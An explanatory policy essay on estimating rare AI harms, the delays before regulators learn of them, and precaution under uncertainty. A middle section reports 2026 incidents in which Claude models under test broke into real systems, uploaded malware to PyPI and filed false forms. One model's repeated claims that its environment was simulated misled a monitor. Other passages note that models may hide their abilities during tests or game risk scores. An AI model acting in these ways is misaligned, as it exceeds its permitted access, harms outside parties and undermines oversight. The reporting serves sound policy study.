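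Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on eleven newer open models, using real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

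The forecast can fail in two ways. The trend may stop being linear beyond the range of the test, or the test may lack the kind of query that will turn out to be worst. Suppose that kind makes up one query in 5,000. A test of 500 queries would have a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 would contain about 18. Even a line that closely fitted the other queries would provide no information about those 18.

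Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. With the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of about three. These results are promising, but only someone who can retrain the model can use the method, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

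Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than the chance of one fixed sentence. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate. But the team randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test and the forecast, so most of the unseen queries probably resembled ones in the test. A deployment that brought new kinds of request would be harder to forecast.

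### Counting near misses

Near-miss analysis starts with events that are common enough to count. If a severe harm normally begins with a recognisable precursor, then

rate of severe harm = rate of the precursor × chance that a precursor escalates.

Suppose physicians review 1,250 renewals and find 25, or 2%, in which the AI overlooked a dangerous combination of drugs. Medical records suggest that one in 500 patients who take such a combination dies of it. The estimated death rate without physician review is 0.02 × 0.002, or 1 in 25,000. Officials would have to let the AI treat about 75,000 patients unsupervised to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such death.

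The trial measures the precursor rate fairly well. With 25 cases, the true rate probably lies between 1.3% and 3%. The estimated chance of escalation usually comes from other sources and may be much less certain. If that chance is really 1 in 50, the death rate is 1 in 2,500.

Safeguards complicate the calculation because they can fail together. If a physician and a pharmacist each miss 5% of errors independently, one error in 400 gets past both. But if they rely on the same incomplete record, they may miss the same errors, and as many as one in 20 would get through. Officials therefore need to know how often the pharmacist catches errors that the physician missed, which may be much less than the pharmacist's overall rate of 95%.

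Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used similar arithmetic for language models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, but measured each step instead of assuming it. They ran a set of prompts and kept those with the most extreme answers, say the top 10%. They then generated variations on those prompts, kept the top 10% again, and continued until they reached the behaviour of interest. Four such steps correspond to a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, but each step only involves measuring a 1-in-10 event, which a small sample can do.

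The method needs no access to a model's internal workings, and Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 runs. They used it on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the commercial models, the behaviour they studied was excessively long answers, which waste money but do not injure anyone. The prompts were also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

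Length is convenient because every very long answer also exceeds a moderate limit. Medical harm has no such natural scale, because an answer that omits a minor side effect is not necessarily a step towards one that recommends a fatal dose.

### Do minor and severe failures share causes?

Near-miss analysis works best when the severe harm cannot happen without the precursor. A car cannot hit a child while illegally passing a stopped school bus without making the illegal pass, so counting the illegal passes by Waymo's cars was a sound way to measure that danger. Estimating how often a child would be crossing would still require separate evidence.

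Cruise's record shows the risk of counting whatever minor events are available. Its cars often stopped in the road and blocked fire engines. The car that dragged a pedestrian had misjudged the direction of a collision and tried to pull over. Counting blocked fire engines would not have revealed that fault, and engineers could have prevented the blockages without fixing it.

Fixing the cause of minor errors can make a forecast of severe errors misleadingly reassuring if the severe errors have a different cause. Suppose that, per 10,000 renewals, an AI system makes 100 minor errors because it misreads blurred labels and one severe error because it doesn't ask about pregnancy. An official assumes that one error in 101 will always be severe. When the company improves the label reader and minor errors fall to ten, the official's forecast of severe errors falls by almost 90%, although the true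 rate is still one per 10,000.

There is some experimental evidence of the same problem in language models. In one version of their password game, Schwarzer and Niekum used only the mildest type of attack to forecast the results of the others, and the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Mild attacks still provided some information, but much less than a mixed sample did. Kim and colleagues' ball problem suggests a reason: when one fraction causes most of the errors, the total count mainly measures the model's trouble with that fraction.

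Investigators can partly test whether precursors and severe failures share causes by tracing known severe failures backwards and checking whether each passed through the precursor that officials plan to count. If none did, the precursor's frequency is a poor basis for a forecast. For a new product, investigators may have to use failures of similar products. They can also record near misses by cause, so that a drop in near misses from one cause doesn't hide a lack of improvement in another.

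### What a small experiment can reach

A trial the size of Utah's could provide useful evidence about several kinds of rare fatal error if officials supplemented it with the right tests. Known medical dangers are the easiest to assess. Doctors know roughly how common kidney disease is among people on blood thinners, so a few hundred prepared cases could give a reasonable estimate of how often the AI mishandles it. Counting near misses could help estimate how often the AI overlooks dangerous drug combinations, provided reviewers had the full medical record. Adversarial testing is better for deliberate fraud because officials mainly need to know whether a trick works.

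Extreme-value forecasting suits a chatbot better than a prescription system. A regulator could use 1,000 questions about medicines to forecast the worst answer among 100,000, if the questions resembled what patients would ask and the developer could supply the model's probabilities. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, so extrapolating from 1,000 questions to a billion would go well beyond the evidence.

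Replaying past conversations is useful for failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare. The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million; the chance is about 10%. Estimates for more common failures can also be far off. In their largest error for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

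These methods help little with a fault that has an unknown trigger, has no milder form, and affects a kind of case missing from the tests. They also help little with harms that appear only at scale, such as a market crash. The first evidence of such a harm may be a real injury, and a regulator can then act only as quickly as someone recognises and reports it.

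## How long does it take for a harm to reach regulators and change a rule?

After a harm occurs, somebody has to notice that something went wrong, work out that an AI system was responsible, and report it to an official. The time this takes is the detection delay. The response delay is the time the official then takes to decide what to do and put the decision into effect.

Stopping a harm and tracing its cause can take very different amounts of time. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had run it. Anthropic did not learn that its model was responsible until late July, when it searched its test records, according to its report *Investigating three real-world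 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

### Waiting for reports

Suppose people use a system *λ* times a day, each use causes a harm with probability *p*, and each harm leads to a report with probability *r*. Officials then receive *λpr* reports a day on average, so the expected wait for *k* reports is

*k*/(*λpr*) days.

The reporting probability *r* is the probability that someone recognises a harm, traces it to the system and reports it. If doctors recognise half of the harms, trace half of those to the system and report 40% of the ones they trace, *r* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%.

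Suppose a system issues 10,000 prescriptions a day and makes a severe error in one of every 100,000. An official who needs three reports before acting would wait an average of 30 days if every error were reported, and 300 days if one in ten were. In either case, there is about a 6% chance that the wait would be more than twice the average.

| Prescriptions a day | Wait for three reports, full reporting | Wait for three reports, 10% reporting |
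|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 years | 82 years |
| 1,000 | 300 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 30 days | 300 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 30 days |

Wide use makes rare errors appear much sooner, but the expected number of harms by the *k*-th report is *k*/*r*, however many people use the system. In every row of the table, three patients suffer a severe error by the third report if every error is reported, and 30 do if one in ten is. The larger service also harms people faster while officials decide what to do, making one severe error every day at 100,000 prescriptions a day.

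These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes each harm is reported immediately. A family that takes five months to suspect the AI adds five months to the wait. Officials may also need many more than three reports if the harm is common even without the AI system.

### Growth during the response

The table also assumes constant use, which is unlikely for a successful product. If use doubles every three months and a restriction arrives a year after officials recognise the problem, use will have grown 16-fold in the meantime.

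Suppose the system was issuing 10,000 prescriptions a day at that point. With no growth, it would make about 37 severe errors during the year. With use doubling every three months, it would make about 200, more than half of them in the last three months.

Growth in use also shortens the detection delay. If use starts at 10,000 prescriptions a day and one error in ten leads to a report, the expected number of reports reaches three after about five months instead of ten. Thirty patients have suffered a severe error by then, as before, but use is 3.3 times its original level. If the response then takes a year, about 650 more errors occur during that time.

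| Reporting | Response time | Approximate severe errors before the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | One year | 680 |
| 100% | One year | 245 |
| 10% | Three months | 73 |
| 100% | Three months | 19 |

In this example, a faster response prevents more harm than complete reporting does. The numbers are invented, and no product's use keeps doubling forever. But the pattern should hold whenever use grows quickly enough to double several times before regulators respond.

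### What happened in 2026

Records of real cases rarely include enough dates to measure these delays separately. An exception is a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI models under test acted on real outside systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then started checking its own tests, and over the next three months it disclosed several groups of incidents.

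| What Claude models did | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into outside systems (an early version of Claude Opus 4.6) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Broke into systems at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Submitted 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
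| Sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Apparently late September | 7 October | 9 October |

The break-ins happened after Anthropic asked the models to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Most of the delay came before anyone recognised the problem. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Such a failure is rare by the standards of most sandboxes, but finding it required no more testing because the evidence was already in the company's records. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next. It reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed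 the intrusion. In the formula, *r* was close to zero until another company's disclosure prompted the review.

The first search missed a set of records in which models also had internet access, according to Anthropic's report of 9 September. Staff found those records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that had been discussing an outside review. The records contained the January break-in, which had gone unrecognised for at least six months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as severe.

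This is fairly reassuring, but automated reviewers can make mistakes. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Without the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

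Working out the cause of the incidents took longer than finding them. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. Six weeks later, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because closing the internet connection would prevent the operational failure, but a reckless model might still do damage wherever it next had access.

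The incidents disclosed in October were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their real-world impact as minimal. In some of them, Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, or got around a restriction to reach data. The company did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it makes the account harder for outsiders to check.

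The false tip came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site treated the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model submitted it. Anthropic seems to have taken about ten weeks to find the tip and another week or two to tell the police.

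*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test submitted one visa application through the State Department's public form in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them, so the harm was slight. But if someone had noticed the first application by the end of July, Anthropic could probably have prevented the other 19.

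Most of these dates come from Anthropic, but outsiders may eventually be able to check part of its account, because its agreement with METR gives investigators access to records from outside the period of the break-ins and lets staff share confidential information. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

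### What reporting deadlines can speed up

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The American state laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
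| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU has postponed the main duties on these systems |
| Utah's AI sandbox | Monthly, with a channel open at all times for adverse events | In operation |
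| White House demand to AI companies | Immediately | Announced on 9 October 2026 |

The deadlines in the state laws and the AI Act start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the longest delay in the 2026 cases, which was the time before the company found out. Anthropic told the three organisations about the break-ins three days after finding them, so a 72-hour rule would not have made that notice any earlier, even though the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months or more. For the false tip, the same rule could have cut at most about two weeks from a delay of nearly 12 weeks.

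If use of a product doubles every three months, it grows by about 2% during a 72-hour wait, about 12% during a 15-day wait, and about 85% during an 81-day delay. Shorter deadlines save much less time than a company could save by searching its records every week, but they are still worth having, particularly when a victim could limit the damage by changing a stolen password.

A deadline also matters only if the incident must be reported. California's definition mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The false tip would not have met it, and the break-ins probably would not have either, since they injured nobody. The European definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property as well as to health, but it also requires that the harm has happened. These thresholds reduce the number of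 trivial reports officials receive, but they also exclude many near misses, which are often the earliest evidence of a rare severe harm.

A small company like Doctronic falls outside the frontier laws. If its system made a fatal error, Utah would have to rely on the sandbox's reporting rules. The Utah Office of AI Policy expects monthly reports on safety and adverse events, followed by a meeting to discuss them. A company that used only the monthly report would report an adverse event about two weeks after it happened, on average, though the open channel allows it to report the same day. The public gets a report or announcement each quarter. The sandbox agreement imposes these duties, so unless a permanent law replaces them, they would lapse just as the product could spread freely.

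### How officials responded

The White House reacted to Anthropic's October disclosure within a day. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who oversee advanced AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". But Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties companies would face for ignoring it.

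The European Commission has moved more slowly, but it has stronger powers. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. These requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

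By 6 December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Part of the delay was unavoidable, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Any fine or order to change testing practices would come later still, after an investigation.

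The Commission may not have the authority to act. The AI Act exempts research, and all the break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If it does not, regulators could have to wait until a model is on the market to act on a danger that its developer's tests had already revealed.

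The fastest effective response came from the developer. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the day it saw signs of a problem, and in October it cut web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The company lost some testing but no customers. It would probably be harder to get a company to withdraw a profitable product so quickly, especially if competitors kept selling theirs.

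### From a sandbox to a statute

Regulators can restrict one product much faster than they can change the law. Sandbox officials can stop a dangerous test without waiting for a vote, but their decision does not bind a competitor that sells a similar product outside the sandbox. To restrict that competitor, officials need either existing powers that cover the problem or a new rule.

In the EU, evidence from sandboxes is supposed to reach lawmakers through the national authorities' annual reports, but so far there has been little to report. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and originally gave member states until August 2026 to set up a sandbox. In December 2025 the Commission was still consulting on how sandboxes should operate. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the deadline to August 2027. At that time, only one of the 27 countries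 had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review.

If a country opens its sandbox at the new deadline in August 2027, its first annual report would be due in August 2028. The package of amendments that moved the deadline took about six months to go from the Commission's proposal to a provisional agreement, which is quick for EU legislation. Even at that speed, lawmakers would not agree on a change based on the report before early 2029. A product whose use doubled every three months from August 2027 would by then be used 64 times as much. Authorities can warn the Commission about a serious problem before the annual report, but a formal change would still take months.

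The deadline changed before the sandboxes had produced much evidence. Governments had practical reasons to ask for more time, and they might have learned little from a rushed sandbox. Still, lawmakers revise rules for many reasons, and they can change an "adaptive" law in response to political pressure sooner than in response to safety data.

Utah's route is shorter. By the end of the eleventh month, each company sends the AI office an annual report on safety, benefits and lessons learned, in which it can ask for an extension or a change in the law. Under that timetable, Doctronic's report would have been due in September 2026, a few months before the legislature's next regular session in January. The session lasts only about seven weeks, so lawmakers would normally not take up a fault discovered in April until the following January.

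The company writes the report and chooses whether to request new legislation. It has much more reason to ask for permanent permission than for a new restriction. Officials can recommend restrictions themselves, but they would depend heavily on the company's data to justify them.

Utah's law on mental health chatbots shows that a programme of this kind can quickly lead to a statute. But that law followed a period of study and does not appear to have been a reaction to injuries in a sandbox test. Statutes that lawmakers changed because a sandbox revealed a rare, severe harm are much harder to find.

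## Is it reasonable to wait for evidence when the first failure could be catastrophic?

Adaptive regulation relies on officials being able to change a rule after a product fails, so that they can protect later users. A catastrophe may leave them no chance to do so. Supporters and critics of adaptive regulation disagree about how often a first failure would be that severe, and about what officials should do when they can't tell.

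### The case for learning first

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that both sides still cite. When a technology is new, governments can control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Supporters of adaptive regulation think the dilemma is less severe if early rules are easy to change. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who study environmental and risk regulation, distinguish rules that officials revise after planned reviews from rules that adjust automatically when a measurement changes. With either kind, an early mistake should do less damage than it would in a permanent statute.

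Lawmakers can easily make mistakes when they regulate AI early. Some laws impose extra duties on models that took more than a set amount of computing power to train. But developers have since found that models perform better when they do more computing while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), led by Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites such thresholds as an example of rules that technical change may undermine. An older rule that a doctor must see a patient in person before making a diagnosis may also block a useful diagnostic tool that nobody had imagined when lawmakers wrote it.

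Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If easier renewals would keep people on their heart medicine, some patients will die because a cautious regulator made them wait.

Supporters also argue that supervised use teaches officials things they could not work out in advance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants regulators to gather evidence on how rules work in practice instead of relying only on expert judgment. Another legal scholar, Sofia Ranchordás, counts better-informed policymakers among the main potential benefits of sandboxes, along with innovation and legal certainty. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that officials who work closely with companies learn first-hand about the technology and the effects of their own rules. They can then adjust or add rules and repeal ineffective ones. Nabil concedes that many American sandboxes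 have struggled to attract applicants and to turn their findings into wider reform.

Some people go further and would delay major new rules until there is evidence of harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect several statements of this view and criticise it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past cases to check them against.

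These positions are reasonable for harms that officials can observe, count and reverse. A government that banned every product with an imaginable fault would ban nearly everything. But the same standard of evidence can be impossible to meet for a catastrophe before it happens.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried that governments would learn of a technology's harms too late to correct them easily. If the first failure is catastrophic, they might learn too late to prevent the damage.

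Evidence about AI is slow to arrive for several reasons. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years. Tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Outsiders can't repeat much of the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies that officials may want to restrict therefore hold much of the information officials would like to have.

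Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased as well as late. Researchers find it easier to measure whether a chatbot uses an insult than whether it subtly favours one group over another, so the subtler problem gets less attention. Unprecedented harms have no record at all. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. By the exact version of the rule of three, nine clean flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, so the record should not have reassured anyone, but it helped persuade people to discount safety warnings.

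Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind them, which other developers could have learned from. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice to companies on writing documents that limit the risk of lawsuits. According to this advice, an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later be used against the company in court. A company that follows such advice may have less evidence of danger than its staff could have provided.

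The tobacco and fossil fuel industries promoted doubtful science and then cited the lack of agreement as a reason to wait. Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same tactic in AI. They criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that asked for strong evidence before governments adopt highly committal rules, because five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed business affiliations. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Such ties justify checking an argument carefully, but it could still be right. Given the history of tobacco, a better test for officials is whether the people calling for more evidence are also helping to produce it.

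### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on the distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a certain kind of model. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule.

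They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it makes process rules more necessary, because those rules would give officials the information they lack. They list 15 such rules, including independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and documented procedures for shutting a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one. The reporting laws in California and New York came later.

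*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends several kinds of "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is limited. Support for such policies is probably the widest area of agreement in the debate. Somebody who expects AI to be safe can support a reporting rule because the reports should confirm that, and an unnecessary rule would mostly create paperwork. Casper and colleagues may take that burden a little too lightly, since a full independent assessment is a much bigger job for a small company than for Google. They reply that large developers have already promised to do the most demanding items.

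Process rules can't resolve the whole dispute, because a company could register its model, document the risks, publish the results and still cause a catastrophe. At some point officials have to decide whether to allow the product.

### A worked decision

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system has a hidden fault that causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 uses, and a 90% chance that it has no such fault. A trial of 1,250 uses then passes without a catastrophe. If the fault exists, the chance of this clean result is

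(1 − 1/100,000)¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.9876.

If it doesn't exist, the chance is 1. By Bayes' theorem, the official's belief in the fault should now be

(0.1 × 0.9876) / (0.1 × 0.9876 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.099, or 9.9%.

The official is right to have barely changed their mind after the trial, because a faulty system would almost always have passed it. It would take about 75,000 clean uses to lower the official's belief that the system is faulty to 5%, and about 240,000 to lower it to 1%.

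Suppose, with invented figures, that wide use means a million uses and brings $10 billion in benefits. If the fault exists, wide use is practically certain to cause a catastrophe costing *H* billion dollars. The official still has to choose among three options.

The first is to launch now. With a 10% chance of the fault, this is worth 10 − 0.1*H* on average.

The second is to restrict the system permanently to uses in which it can't cause the catastrophe. That is worth $4 billion, whatever *H* is.

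The third is to delay for a year of much better testing, at a cost of $1 billion in lost benefits and expenses. Suppose the tests would find the fault 80% of the time if it existed. There is a 90% chance that the system is sound and launches safely, an 8% chance that the tests find a fault and the official falls back on the restricted version, and a 2% chance that they miss one. The value of delay is therefore

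0.9 × 10 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × (10 − *H*) − 1 = 8.52 − 0.02*H*.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Launch now | Delay and test | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $8.3 billion | $4 billion |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $7.5 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $6.5 billion | $4 billion |
| $500 billion | −$40 billion | −$1.5 billion | $4 billion |

Launching is best if the catastrophe would cost less than about $18.5 billion, and delaying is best if it would cost between that and about $226 billion. Above $226 billion or so, restriction is best because even a 2% chance of missing the fault is too expensive.

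Delay beats launching when

chance that the tests catch a fault × loss avoided by catching it > cost of the delay.

Here the chance is 8%, and the loss avoided is *H* minus the $6 billion of benefits lost by switching to the restricted version. If officials learn nothing during the delay, it fails this test no matter how severe the catastrophe would be. If they spent the year on another trial of 1,250 ordinary uses, their chance of seeing an existing fault would be only 1.2%. Delay would then never be the best option. Officials should launch if the catastrophe would cost less than $60 billion and restrict the system if it would cost more.

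If delay costs more than about $4.3 billion, it is not the best choice at any level of harm, even with the better tests.

The result is very different for a harm that officials can stop. Suppose the same fault, at the same rate, kills one patient at a time, and officials withdraw the system after the third death. If they value each life at $10 million, a faulty system costs $30 million before they withdraw it. With a 10% chance of the fault, the expected loss is $3 million, far less than the $1 billion cost of delay. In medicine, part of that $1 billion would be the value of lives lost because of the delay. Launching and learning is therefore sensible in this case, though it could be disastrous in the earlier one, where the probability of failure is the same.

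### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out a general version of this argument for irreversible decisions, such as building on a wild landscape. They showed that it can be worth holding back even when building looks better on average, because someone who holds back can still choose after learning more.

Suppose a dam would be worth $10 million but would permanently flood a canyon. In ten years, people will learn whether the intact canyon is worth $16 million or nothing, with equal probability. The canyon is worth $8 million on average, so building the dam is the better choice if the government must decide now. If the government can wait, it can keep the canyon if it turns out to be valuable and build the dam otherwise, which is worth $13 million on average. Economists call the extra $3 million an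 option value, and the government should wait unless waiting costs more than that.

In the AI example, if a catastrophe would cost $50 billion, the year of better testing is worth up to $3.5 billion. A second trial of 1,250 uses is worth about $55 million.

This reasoning is often used to support precaution, but it depends on information arriving while the government waits. That happens in the canyon example, but some faults in an AI system might appear only when people use it, and a government that forbade all use would learn nothing about them. In that case the argument supports small steps that officials can reverse, which supporters of staged rules also want. Releasing a model's weights is different because nobody can recall the copies.

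Waiting is also reasonable only if it leaves the other options open. A patient who dies for lack of a treatment can't benefit from its later approval. A less careful competitor might replace a developer that pauses, and an emergency rule might create an industry that lobbies to keep it. These losses are also irreversible, though they would usually be much smaller than those from the worst AI catastrophes.

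### Problems with precaution

Precaution can cause deaths if it keeps a safer substitute off the market. Suppose doctors make a fatal error in one of every 20,000 prescription renewals and an AI system would do so in one of every 100,000. If patients renew ten million prescriptions a year, the doctors' errors kill 500 people and the system's would kill 100. Delaying the system for a year to confirm that it is safe would therefore result in 400 more deaths. Few people would blame the regulator for them, because they would look like ordinary medical errors.

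The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Sunstein argues that the strict form of this principle gives no guidance when both action and inaction are dangerous. A more useful version would compare the two dangers, but this requires probabilities that may be little better than guesses.

The 10% starting belief in the worked decision is only an example, and a different one could change the decision. An official who started at 1% would launch the system unless the catastrophe would cost more than about $131 billion, compared with $18.5 billion at 10%. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, restricting the system is better than launching it whenever the chance of the fault is above about one in 170,000. Few people could say whether their own belief was above or below that figure. With a large enough imagined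 loss, an official who reasoned this way would restrict almost any product.

This is a serious objection to using such calculations as a formula for bans. But officials can't avoid the problem by declining to state a probability. If they allow a launch that could cause $500 billion of damage when the restricted version is available, they are acting as if the chance of the fault were below 1.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no record exists to check such a number, whether it is low or high.

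Officials can at least ask why someone believes there is a hidden fault. The belief deserves more weight if somebody can describe how the failure would happen and which parts of the sequence testers have already seen. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Those predictions gave people a reason to look for the damage. A warning is much more useful if it leads to a test than if it supports only a permanent ban.

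### Safeguards triggered by measured capabilities

Some AI companies have tried to avoid this disagreement by making if-then commitments, promising to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might have to block more requests and better protect the model's weights against theft.

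People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because those who think the danger is decades away expect the rule to impose no burden for a long time. The rule also lets developers act, in principle, before anyone is hurt, because its trigger is a capability rather than an injury.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, 12 companies had published or updated similar frameworks. These vary a good deal. OpenAI's requires the company to halt development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a specified standard, while some others leave more to managers' judgment.

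A model could cross a threshold without anyone noticing. The AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor showed that a capability can go from apparently absent to reliable in one generation. A model may also hide its abilities during a test, or testers may not find the prompts that bring them out. Developers can partly allow for this by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level, as Google DeepMind does with "alert thresholds" meant to give early warning. But a lower trigger produces more false alarms, which cost money and may make people less willing to respond.

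In practice, companies have had trouble telling whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when they tested for it. Anthropic (2026) wrote, in a post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

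Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway in May 2025 and found them manageable. Other developers also added safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous. This is a fairly encouraging example of precaution under uncertainty, but Anthropic found that the same uncertainty weakened its case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

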